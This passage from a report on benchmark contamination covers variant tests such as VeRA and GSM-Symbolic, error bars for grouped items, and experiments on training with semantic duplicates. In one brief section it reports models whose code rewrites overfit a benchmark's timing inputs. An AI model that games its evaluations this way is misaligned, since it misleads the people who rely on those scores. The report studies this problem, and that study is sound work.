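|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 (−0.9 to +1.6) | 1 |
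| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 (−3.0 to +0.9) | 10 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 (−9.8 to −4.3) | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 (−17.0 to −11.4) | 16 |

Scores clearly fell only on the AIME problems, which are both hard and widely copied. They fell twice as far on the 2024 problems as on the 2025 ones, which had been in circulation for less time. GSM8K problems are also widely copied, but they are easy, so familiarity could add little to the scores. Beyond-AIME problems are hard but much less widely used.

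Beyond-AIME is the main control. Subtracting its drop from the AIME 2024 drop gives the excess:

14.21 − 1.04 = 13.17 points

All 16 models lost more on AIME 2024 than on Beyond-AIME, and the 95% interval for the excess is 9.9 to 16.4 points. Eleven of the 100 Beyond-AIME variants only restate the original problem, which lowers the average drop on that benchmark, but attributing the whole drop to the other 89 raises it only to about 1.2 points.

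The subtraction assumes that, if the models were familiar with neither benchmark, new values would lower scores by the same number of points on both, which might not be true. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the exam's writers choose values that give such answers. A model that has learned this can reject any answer outside that range. But the correct answer to one of VeRA's new instances of an AIME problem is 11,748. The models may therefore lose this check on the new instances, which could lower their scores even if they hadn't memorised any problems.

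AIME 2025 is a better control for this because it has the same format and kind of problem. The difference between the two years is 14.21 − 7.08 = 7.13 points. This probably underestimates the effect of familiarity, since some of the 2025 problems may also have been in the models' training data. If familiarity explains the gap between the years, its effect on AIME 2024 could plausibly be from 7 to 13 points.

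Cheng and colleagues also checked whether they had changed the 2024 problems more than the 2025 ones. They scored each variant from 0 to 1 by how far its numbers and wording differed from the original. The average was 0.28 for 2024 and 0.30 for 2025, so larger edits don't explain the larger drop. They point out, though, that the size of an edit does not measure how much harder the problem has become.

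### Do other variant writers give the same result?

GPT-5 wrote the variants and was also one of the 16 models tested. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the AIME comparison using variants from two other writers.

| Variant writer | Drop on AIME 2024 | Drop on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 points | 7.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.1 points | 6.3 points |

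The results are similar enough to rule out a quirk of GPT-5 as the main cause. But all three writers may still have made the AIME problems harder in the same way, for example by choosing less convenient numbers.

The individual scores suggest that GPT-5 has a small advantage on its own questions. Its change in score from the original questions was better than the average model's by about 1 point on GSM8K and 3 points on both Beyond-AIME and AIME 2025. But on AIME 2024 it lost 15.3 points, slightly more than average. An advantage of this size could affect the ranking of models with similar scores, but it can't explain why all 16 models lost points.

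Some models' scores fell much more than others'. MiniMax M2 dropped 29.0 points on AIME 2024, while GPT-5.1-chat-latest dropped only 2.7, from a much lower starting score of 48.7%. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

### What two failed solutions suggest

Cheng and colleagues describe two cases in which a model solved the original problem but failed a new instance. In the first, DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking solved a problem about placing chips on a 5 × 5 grid, but when given a 1 × 2 grid, it worked with a 2 × 2 grid instead. The new instance can't have been too hard, because a 1 × 2 grid has only two squares. The model seems to have kept the square shape of the original grid.

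In the second problem, each corner of a regular octagon is randomly coloured red or blue. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The solution requires cases with up to four blue corners. Gemini 3 Pro solved this problem but failed the version with twelve corners, which requires cases with up to six. It handled the cases with up to four blue corners correctly and went wrong at five.

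The second failure is weaker evidence that the model had seen the octagon problem before. An octagon has 256 possible colourings and a twelve-sided figure has 4,096, so the new instance takes more work. A model that had never seen the octagon problem could make the same mistake.

Even if familiarity caused the drop, we would not know how the models became familiar with AIME. It could have happened by any of the three routes described earlier, including choosing model versions by their AIME scores, which needs no AIME problems in the training data. Cheng and colleagues suggest a stronger test that uses two sets of problems, one published after all the models' training data ended and one older. If familiarity causes the drop, it should appear only on the older set.

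### Why harder variants made AMO-Bench easier

VeRA's hardened variants change the problem itself and are meant to be more difficult, but models scored higher on them in AMO-Bench. The 16 models averaged 31.8% on the original olympiad problems and 44.6% on the hardened variants that passed the audit.

One likely reason is regression to the mean. When items are selected for an extreme result, a new measurement of them, or of similar items, is usually less extreme. The problems in AMO-Bench were selected because strong models found them difficult. Some of that difficulty comes from the kind of problem and some from details of the particular version, such as an awkward special case. A new problem based on an old one may be of the same kind but lack those details, and so be easier.

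The effect also works in the other direction, so problems that models find unusually easy tend to have harder variants. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar pattern across successive models, with accuracy mostly rising on questions where it had been low and mostly falling where it had been high.

For the hardened variants of four sets of problems, Cheng and colleagues fitted a line:

accuracy on variants ≈ 30 + 0.47 × accuracy on originals

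On the fitted line, the two accuracies are equal at about 57%. Sets tend to become harder if they start above this level and easier if they start below it. AMO-Bench starts at 31.75%, so the line predicts 30 + 0.47 × 31.75 = 44.9%, close to the actual result. The fit uses only four points, however, and regression is not the only cause. The hardened variants are more open to systematic search, as described earlier, and they had to pass VeRA's judge, which rejects answers it can't check reliably and so removes some of the hardest candidates.

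Regression is a possible objection to the main comparison. AIME 2024 starts at 84%, where one would expect a fall from regression, while Beyond-AIME starts at 58%, where one would expect almost no change. Beyond-AIME would therefore be a poor control if new instances behaved like hardened variants.

Several results suggest that this is not the main explanation. Cheng and colleagues used all 30 AIME problems from each year, so they did not select the easy ones. New instances also keep the original computation, so they should keep more of its difficulty than hardened variants do. Scores on GSM8K started even higher than on AIME, at 95%, and did not fall. Three models scored above 70% on the original Beyond-AIME problems and lost an average of only 2.3 points on the new instances.

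### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known claim based on falling scores came in 2024, when Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on GSM-Symbolic, for which they had made 50 new instances of each of 100 GSM8K problems. By their figures, 22 of the models scored lower than on the original problems. Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation and hypothesised that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

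The statistical test used to support this result treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. For Gemma2-9b-it, this method gave the average over the 50 new sets a standard error of about 0.4 points. But the model's 87.0% on the originals comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Ignoring that error makes the difference between the two scores look far more certain than it is.

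Ivanova and colleagues made this criticism in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts). When they allowed for uncertainty in both scores, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new instances and one did significantly better. The other 21 may still have dropped by a few points, because 100 originals are too few to detect a change that small. When they compared seven less closely related models as a group, they found weak evidence of an overall drop.

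They also found that the new instances could contain harder numbers. In one original problem, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls make 62 toys. The template drew the total from 100 to 500, so it could not produce the original problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated the chance of doing all three calculations correctly at 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall loss of 5.9 points, although the estimate covers only one template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than a point.

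Mirzadeh and colleagues later replied that Gemma2-9b-it made few arithmetic errors. In its written solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem needs four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic might therefore explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

They accepted that their results were not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains, so a model that succeeds with one name and fails with another does not understand it. This is a reasonable argument about reliability, but it does not show that the models had memorised the originals. A model that makes random slips would be equally unreliable on the originals and the variants, so it should score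 about the same on both.

### A second look at the same models

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, so it compared each original with new instances of the same problem. They found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models.

They then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. For the toy problem, the values 62, 31, 8 and 9 give about 5.1, while a new instance with 300, 50, 60 and 70 gives about 7.8. Across the whole set, the new instances had significantly larger numbers than the originals. After they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

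In another test, the models wrote a short Python program, and Python did the arithmetic. Large numbers no longer had a significant effect. For phi-2, the difference between originals and new instances also disappeared, which suggests that the model could set up the problems correctly but couldn't do the arithmetic reliably.

Larger numbers did not seem to explain the change in Gemma 2 9B or Mathstral 7B. Długosz and colleagues think learned patterns best explain it, but the change appeared only with the original prompt format, so the models may have been sensitive to the format instead. The study covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and its results provide little evidence about current systems.

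### When the irrelevant detail is relevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a detail to each problem that was meant not to affect the answer. This lowered scores much more than new values did. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the original questions were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. These produced almost the same drop as in 2024. But GPT-5.5 judged the added details to be truly irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 questions. On those 117, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

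Some of the rejected details would affect a sensible reader's answer. For example, one basketball question said that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth two points instead of three. A model that corrected the player's total was marked wrong.

The result shows that ambiguous wording can cause a very large drop. However, the filter may also have removed tempting but irrelevant details, leaving an easier test. A second checking model kept about 36% of the questions, while the first kept 12%, so the two models often differed on which questions were ambiguous. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either filter.

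### Why 1,500 variants may be worth 59 problems

The dispute over GSM-Symbolic is partly about how much information its 5,000 questions contain. If a model can't solve one variant of a problem about shared toys, it will probably fail many of the other 49. Each additional variant therefore adds less information than an unrelated problem would.

The usual measure of this similarity is the intra-class correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between groups, which here are families of variants. It ranges from 0, where the result for one variant doesn't help predict the results for others in its family, to 1, where a model solves either all the variants in a family or none.

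For n variants in equal families of m, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of unrelated problems that would give an equally precise average. With 30 families of 50 variants and ρ = 0.5, it is

1,500 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) = 1,500 / 25.5 ≈ 59

The next table shows the effect of adding variants or families, again with ρ = 0.5. The last column gives the standard error for a model that scores 70%.

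| Families | Variants per family | Total variants | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 8.4 points |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 40 | 7.2 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 59 | 6.0 points |
| 750 | 2 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

With 30 families, the effective sample size cannot exceed 30/0.5 = 60, however many variants each family has. Treating the 1,500 variants as unrelated would give a standard error of 1.2 points, about a fifth of the correct value.

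Even a low correlation matters in large families. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, where the effective sample is about 29% of the apparent one. The correlation can be much higher in practice. The DiagnosticIQ test has 6,690 questions that came from 118 rules, and De Silva and colleagues estimate that they carry as much information as about 130 independent questions. This would mean a ρ of about 0.9 if every rule had the same number of questions.

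### How to calculate the error bars

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the actual results to estimate how similar the members of a group are. In the formula below, s is the score on one question, s̄ is the average of all the scores, and i and j are two different questions from the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all such pairs

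If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole family, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. When all families are the same size, a simpler method gives nearly the same result. It averages the scores within each family and treats those averages as the data, so 30 families give 30 data points.

Miller tried the method on MGSM, a multilingual maths test with 250 problems, each in ten languages. The translations of a problem form a group, much as paraphrases do. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent. The formula for effective sample size then gives a ρ of about 0.28, which makes the test equivalent to roughly 700 independent questions.

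The standard error of a *change* in score can be smaller, because an original and its variants tend to be hard or easy together. Miller makes this point about two models answering the same questions, but it also applies to one model answering two versions of each problem. Suppose the scores on originals and on family averages each have a standard error of 7 points. If the two scores were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard error of 9.9 points. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error falls to 4.4 points. One gets this smaller error by subtracting each original's score from its own family's average, then calculating the standard error of those differences.

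These methods become unreliable when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small benchmarks with grouped questions and found that even clustered confidence intervals were too narrow. It recommends Bayesian methods that model the groups directly. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for clustered standard errors, which is more than a set of thirty AIME problems provides.

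### The uncertainty that VeRA's intervals leave out

VeRA calculates its intervals using the 16 models as the data points. The intervals therefore show how much the average change might vary if one tested other models of the same kind on the same problems, but not how much it might vary with other problems. All 16 models answered the same questions, so if a few of the AIME 2024 problems happened to produce unusually hard variants, all the models would lose points together, and their agreement would make the result look more certain than it was.

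The 16 models are not fully independent either. Three are versions of Seed-1.6, and another three are versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. Similar models are likely to fail on the same variants, so a drop in all 16 scores is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

To see how much the choice of problems could matter, suppose the average change varied between the 30 families with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error of the overall average would then be 25/√30, or about 4.6 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 9.3 points either side. The AIME 2024 interval would run from a loss of about 5 points to a loss of 24, which is clearly different from zero. The AIME 2025 interval would run from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 16, and the 7-point difference between the two years could easily be due to chance.

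The 25-point spread is an assumption, and a smaller spread would give narrower intervals. The repeat runs with Gemini and Claude don't resolve this uncertainty, because they used the same 60 original problems. Drawing 50 more variants from each family wouldn't help much either. New instances from other AIME years would be more useful, since each year adds 30 new families.

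## Does a high score on variants prove generalisation?

A model that does as well on variants as on the original problems does not depend on the originals' exact wording or values. It may still depend on having been trained on many problems of the same kind. In VeRA's comparison, models did no worse on new instances of GSM8K problems, so they can evidently do school maths with unfamiliar numbers. But school maths is very common in training data, so the result is weak evidence of how models would do on rarer kinds of problem.

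### How far is the test from the training data?

Cheng and colleagues had to consider this distance because VeRA's programs can produce training data as easily as test questions. They say a developer can separate the two by training a model on some draws from a family and testing it on others, or by keeping whole families out of training.

In the apple family, for example, someone has n apples and gives away k. The table shows four tests for a model trained on a thousand problems drawn from this family.

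| What is new | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A practised draw, retold as a story about a market stall | The model does not depend on the exact text |
| Values | 63 apples, of which 25 go to a friend | It can apply a practised computation to new numbers |
| Family | The giver later buys more apples | It can work out a computation it has not practised |
| Benchmark | Word problems by other writers, in another format | The skill is not tied to one source of problems |

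Holding out individual draws tests a model only on new values, while holding out whole families also tests it on new computations. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers document which families a model has trained on, because without that record nobody can tell which of these tests the model has passed. Outsiders testing a commercial model usually lack that record.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) measured several of these distances. They used programs that generate puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, where a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver must apply it to another grid. (ARC-AGI is unrelated to the ARC science questions discussed earlier.) The table gives their results for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model they trained on the generated puzzles.

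| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sizes | New draws from the same families | 54.4% |
| Small grids | Same rules, small grids | 68.5% |
| Small grids | Same rules, large grids | 24.3% |
| Large grids | Same rules, large grids | 65% |
| Mixed sizes | Original ARC-AGI puzzles | 3.5% |

The fall from 68.5% to 24.3% is the most informative result, because the rules stayed the same and only the grids grew. The model solved 65% of large grids after training on large grids, so their difficulty alone doesn't explain the fall. The 3.5% is harder to interpret, because the original puzzles are both new and more difficult. Nishat and colleagues did not report a test on new families from the same generators, which would have separated the two causes. The average of 54.4% is misleading, because in a closer look at 191 families, the model did well on only about 50 and solved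 almost nothing in many of the others.

Training on generated families can transfer much better than this. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in generated environments. Its average score rose by 0.56 on held-out tasks from the training families and by 0.63 on unseen families of optimisation problems. It rose less, by 0.24 and 0.16, on two groups of families with a different decision structure or less freedom to experiment. The model also gained 2.84 points on parts of an outside test of tool use. In a simulated shop, it made 3.4 times as much money as before training, though this figure comes from only five runs before training and five after.

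### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training a model on some items of a benchmark improves its score on the rest, and whether any improvement extends beyond that benchmark. They split each benchmark in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related control benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training items.

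They call a gain shallow generalisation if it reaches the unseen half but not the control. It is more than memorisation, because the model improves on items it did not train on, but the improvement stays within one benchmark.

They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- MuSR's murder mysteries each come from a tree of facts about two suspects. The researchers generated a new story from the same tree, or first changed facts that don't affect the answer.
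- For ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, they reworded the text, shuffled the clues and replaced categories, such as colours with shapes, in various combinations.
- For MBPP's Python exercises, they reworded the task and had Claude write different solutions, which had to pass the original tests.

The control for MuSR was True Detective, a set of difficult detective stories. For ZebraLogic it was the harder ARC science questions, and for MBPP it was HumanEval. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Similar texts" are passages from Olmo 3's training data that resemble the benchmark items but are not duplicates.

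| Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR:** none | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| New story, same facts | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| Similar texts | | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic:** none | | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reworded | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
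| Reworded, shuffled and replaced | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Similar texts | | 22.9 | |
| **MBPP:** none | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Reworded, with new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts | | 48.8 | 53.1 |

MuSR fits the pattern best. Training on duplicates of 125 mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points on both those mysteries and the other 125, while accuracy hardly changed in the control. Training on exact copies helped no more than training on new stories. Training on the similar texts made little difference, so the subject matter alone does not explain the gain.

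Olmo 3 may have learned how its teacher solves murder mysteries. In a shorter training run, it reached 86% to 87% with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scores 91.6%. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the solutions instead, Olmo 3 reached 81% to 83%. Both times it scored a few points below its teacher. Training it on Claude's solutions to other kinds of puzzle would show how much of the gain depends on training on murder mysteries.

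### The results that do not fit

On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that the combined changes made the training puzzles and their solutions too different from those in the test. Exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points, but Olmo 3 had already trained on many of those puzzles, so some of the gain may come from restoring what it had learned from them.

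On MBPP, exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which is close to plain memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. They also raised the HumanEval control by 11.7 points, so the gain was not shallow by the researchers' definition.

The statistical evidence is also stronger for the HumanEval gain than for the gain on MBPP's unseen half. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the 7.2-point MBPP gain has a standard error of about 4.8 points, and the HumanEval gain has a standard error of about 5.4. Only the HumanEval gain is more than twice its standard error. Seeing each exercise solved in several ways may simply have made the model better at writing short Python functions, which both benchmarks test.

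Only one of the three benchmarks therefore clearly shows shallow generalisation. The experiments also trained only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole model might have had different effects.

### A more realistic dose

In those experiments, the model trained on almost nothing but duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore ran another set with a rate of duplication based on their search of Olmo 3's data. For MBPP, about 40% of the training items in the closest 0.1% were semantic duplicates of a given test problem:

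0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000

They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no duplicates of its mysteries in Olmo 3's data. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated sets, they replaced 500 of these examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. The table gives accuracy after ten passes over the training set.

| Model | Half | Before | Clean training | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
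|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 49.9% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 55.4% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 55.5% | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points over clean training, and the difference was statistically significant for all three models. For Olmo 3, the two versions were still level after five passes. About half of the gap at the tenth pass arose because the clean version's score had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0% since the fifth.

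The rate is realistic for any one test item but not for the benchmark as a whole. All 125 seen mysteries had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose exercises are about as common as any in programming, and a typical training set probably contains far fewer puzzles like MuSR's.

For the unseen half, moreover, the added mysteries are practice at the same kind of puzzle, not duplicates. A developer might get much the same gain by training a model on other generated murder mysteries, without using MuSR at all.

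### Why an unseen half can look clean

People often check for contamination by comparing scores on items that may have leaked with scores on items that did not. After training on semantic duplicates, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.6% on the seen half and 74.7% on the unseen half, both 11 to 15 points higher than after clean training. The gap between the halves was only 3 points, so comparing them would understate the effect of contamination.

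Splitting by base sample, described earlier, keeps each mystery's variants on one side of the split, but it doesn't solve this because all the mysteries share the same structure. New instances have the same weakness if the model has been trained on other problems from the same family. To detect the effect, a tester needs either a version of the model without the extra training, which only the developer is likely to have, or a control from outside the benchmark.

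Spiesberger and colleagues' controls were too weak to show how far the gains generalised. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. If the stories in that test are far beyond a model's ability, its score may stay flat even when its reasoning improves. The test was also small, with a standard error of about 3 points on each score, so a real gain of several points could have gone unnoticed. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on True Detective after training on semantic duplicates, which suggests that some of the benefit may have carried over.

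One recommendation is to choose a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. But two benchmarks from the same field may not measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on two tests of the same capability. Sometimes rankings agreed more closely between benchmarks with a similar design than between benchmarks meant to measure the same thing.

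A similar label is therefore not enough to make a task a good control for the target. A strong correlation between their scores across models is not enough either, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. It would be more convincing to show that some other training, such as a broad course in logic, raises both scores. If training on murder mysteries then raised only the target score, that would be evidence that the gain was narrow.

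### Do updated benchmarks resist contamination?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark whose items have leaked. They started with models in which three detection methods had found no contamination, then trained them on the original test items so they could compare each model before and after contamination. The study covered five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

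They scored each kind of update by two measures, both from 0 to 1:

- Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the updated version.
- Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination.

Both measures compare results question by question because average scores can hide large changes. For example, a model might solve only questions 1 and 2 of five original questions, then only questions 4 and 5 of the updated versions. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but only question 3 has the same result, so fidelity is 0.2.

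Mild contamination meant one pass over the test items mixed with 20,000 other examples, and intensive contamination meant three passes over the test items alone. These are the average results on MMLU for some of the updates:

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
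| Clean-Eval (rewording and back-translation) | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Six changes to questions and options combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New question that requires analysis of the same topic | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Light rewording kept the questions much the same but gave almost no protection against contamination, which matches the earlier finding for programming problems. New questions gave much better protection, but uncontaminated models often got different results on them than on the originals. None of the 20 updates both protected well and kept these models' results the same, and none that preserved the questions' meaning gave significantly better protection than the original on every benchmark.

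Some of the low fidelity came from faulty updates. The original question "At what age can you vote?" became a long question about voting in the United States, which made the official answer wrong. In another case, a question about the products of one chemical reaction became a comparison with other reactions of the same type, which is harder and tests something else.

Low fidelity is therefore not always a fault. If a model answers 70% of two unrelated sets of questions correctly, and the questions are paired at random, it will get both right or both wrong in about 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). A fidelity of 0.666 is not far above that, which suggests the updated benchmark is close to a new test on the same subjects. That would explain its high resistance, since memorised answers to the old questions would be of little use.

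High fidelity can be just as misleading. On RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, translation into Chinese scored above 0.95 on both measures. The clean models presumably got most of these questions wrong in either language, so translation could hardly change their results.

New MMLU questions showed high resistance, while training on one half of MuSR helped with the other, probably because the benchmarks are built differently. MMLU covers many subjects, and learning one fact rarely helps with a question about another. MuSR's mysteries all have two suspects and the same kinds of clue, so a method that works for one tends to work for the rest. A benchmark with one repeated structure is therefore easier to practise for, even if every item is new.

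### When a model learns the generator

A program that generates variants can supply unlimited new items, but they all follow the patterns built into it. In VeRA's apple family, the answer is always the larger number minus the smaller one. A model trained on enough of these variants could learn that rule, ignore the rest of the text, and still answer every new variant correctly. If the story changed so that Maya has 17 apples and Tom gives her 41 more, the model would answer 24 instead of 58.

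Real generators have less obvious patterns, such as drawing most values from one range or usually making problems harder in the same way. Zheng and colleagues warn that models may learn the kinds of change UniCode makes and so overfit to the system. For example, a model that had often seen "each number must be greater" become "equal numbers are allowed" might answer as if equal numbers were allowed, whatever the rule in the new problem. They suggest that future generators keep changing how they test models.

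UniCode may have this problem, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) documents a similar one in programs. Language models repeatedly rewrote code to make it faster, guided by a benchmark's timings. In one task, the program had to sort work into buckets, and the benchmark's random inputs spread the work evenly. On these inputs, versions by Claude Opus and Gemini ran 8.36 and 6.87 times as fast as the original. On inputs that sent most of the work to a few buckets, they ran only 1.18 and 1.02 times as fast.

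Of 53 improvements that succeeded on the original inputs, 37 (70%) also worked on held-out ones. Some of the failures had nothing to do with overfitting. One faster program showed no gain on a larger input because the speed of the computer's memory limited both it and the original program.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers continuously refresh benchmarks, since new items are harder to duplicate in advance. This protects against recall of particular items, but their results on MuSR show that a model can improve on unseen items after practising on others from the same source. To check for this, a tester can push a setting beyond its usual range, as Nishat and colleagues did with grid size, or compare results on variants from an independently written generator. If a model's score rises over time on variants from only one generator, the model has probably learned patterns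 specific to that generator.

### Is wide coverage enough?

Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a fundamental objection to their concern, which is that shallow generalisation may not matter if models are useful in practice. Developers may not need models that handle unfamiliar kinds of task if they can include all common tasks in the training data. Someone who wants a function that flattens a nested list is no better off if the model has never seen one.

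They accept that this is a valid aim but give two replies. First, developers should say openly when they depart from the usual machine learning assumption that training and test data are strictly separate. That separation makes a test score a fair estimate of performance on new data. If a developer has deliberately covered the test's tasks in training, readers need to know that to interpret the score.

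They also reply that even perfectly filling the gaps between familiar examples may not be the same in practice as handling something outside them. In the grid puzzles, for example, a user with only small grids would have found the model fairly reliable and had no warning of how it performed on large ones. How much this matters depends on how often users' tasks fall outside what the model has practised, which the fine-tuning experiments did not measure.

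Someone who takes the coverage view can claim that a model will solve a certain share of tasks like those in the test. The test doesn't need unseen families to support this claim, but it does need to resemble what people actually ask for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that many benchmarks offer little assurance of this. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, nearly all from before 2025, and 27.0% had used convenient existing data for at least some of their items. One of the paper's examples is AIME, an exam that students take without calculators. Its writers therefore choose easy numbers, so scores on it may not predict how a model handles larger ones. More variants don't correct this if they keep the same limits.

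A claim that a model has become better at reasoning in general needs more evidence than a high score on variants. The test also has to measure reasoning and not some narrower skill, a property called construct validity. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared results with those of similar benchmarks. When papers defined the ability they set out to measure, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

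The MuSR experiment supports the narrower claim. After training on half the mysteries, Olmo 3 solved about 86% of the others, and we can expect roughly the same rate on new two-suspect mysteries of this type. Showing that it had become better at solving mysteries in general would require a gain on other kinds of mystery that it could solve often enough for an improvement to be visible.

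## When are newly written or hidden tests better than variants?

A variant keeps something of its base sample, even if only the structure of the problem. Test-makers can avoid base samples by having people write new problems or by collecting problems published after a model's training cutoff. They can also keep a test private, however they made it.

### New problems that match an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with about as many steps. Someone else then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 also passed a further audit.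 The team then removed more problems until the answers were similar in size to GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

This matching controls for difficulty, the main rival explanation when scores fall on variants. To check how well it had worked, the researchers paid people to pick out the one new problem in a set with four old ones. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

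Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of 2024 scored about the same on both tests. For a model that scores 80%, the difference between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain the largest drops. Models that gave the GSM8K test text a higher probability tended to lose more. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems.

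Like new instances, GSM1k can show that a model relies on particular problems, but not how much it has gained from training on many similar ones. The more closely the new test matches the old one, the more likely such training is to raise scores on both.

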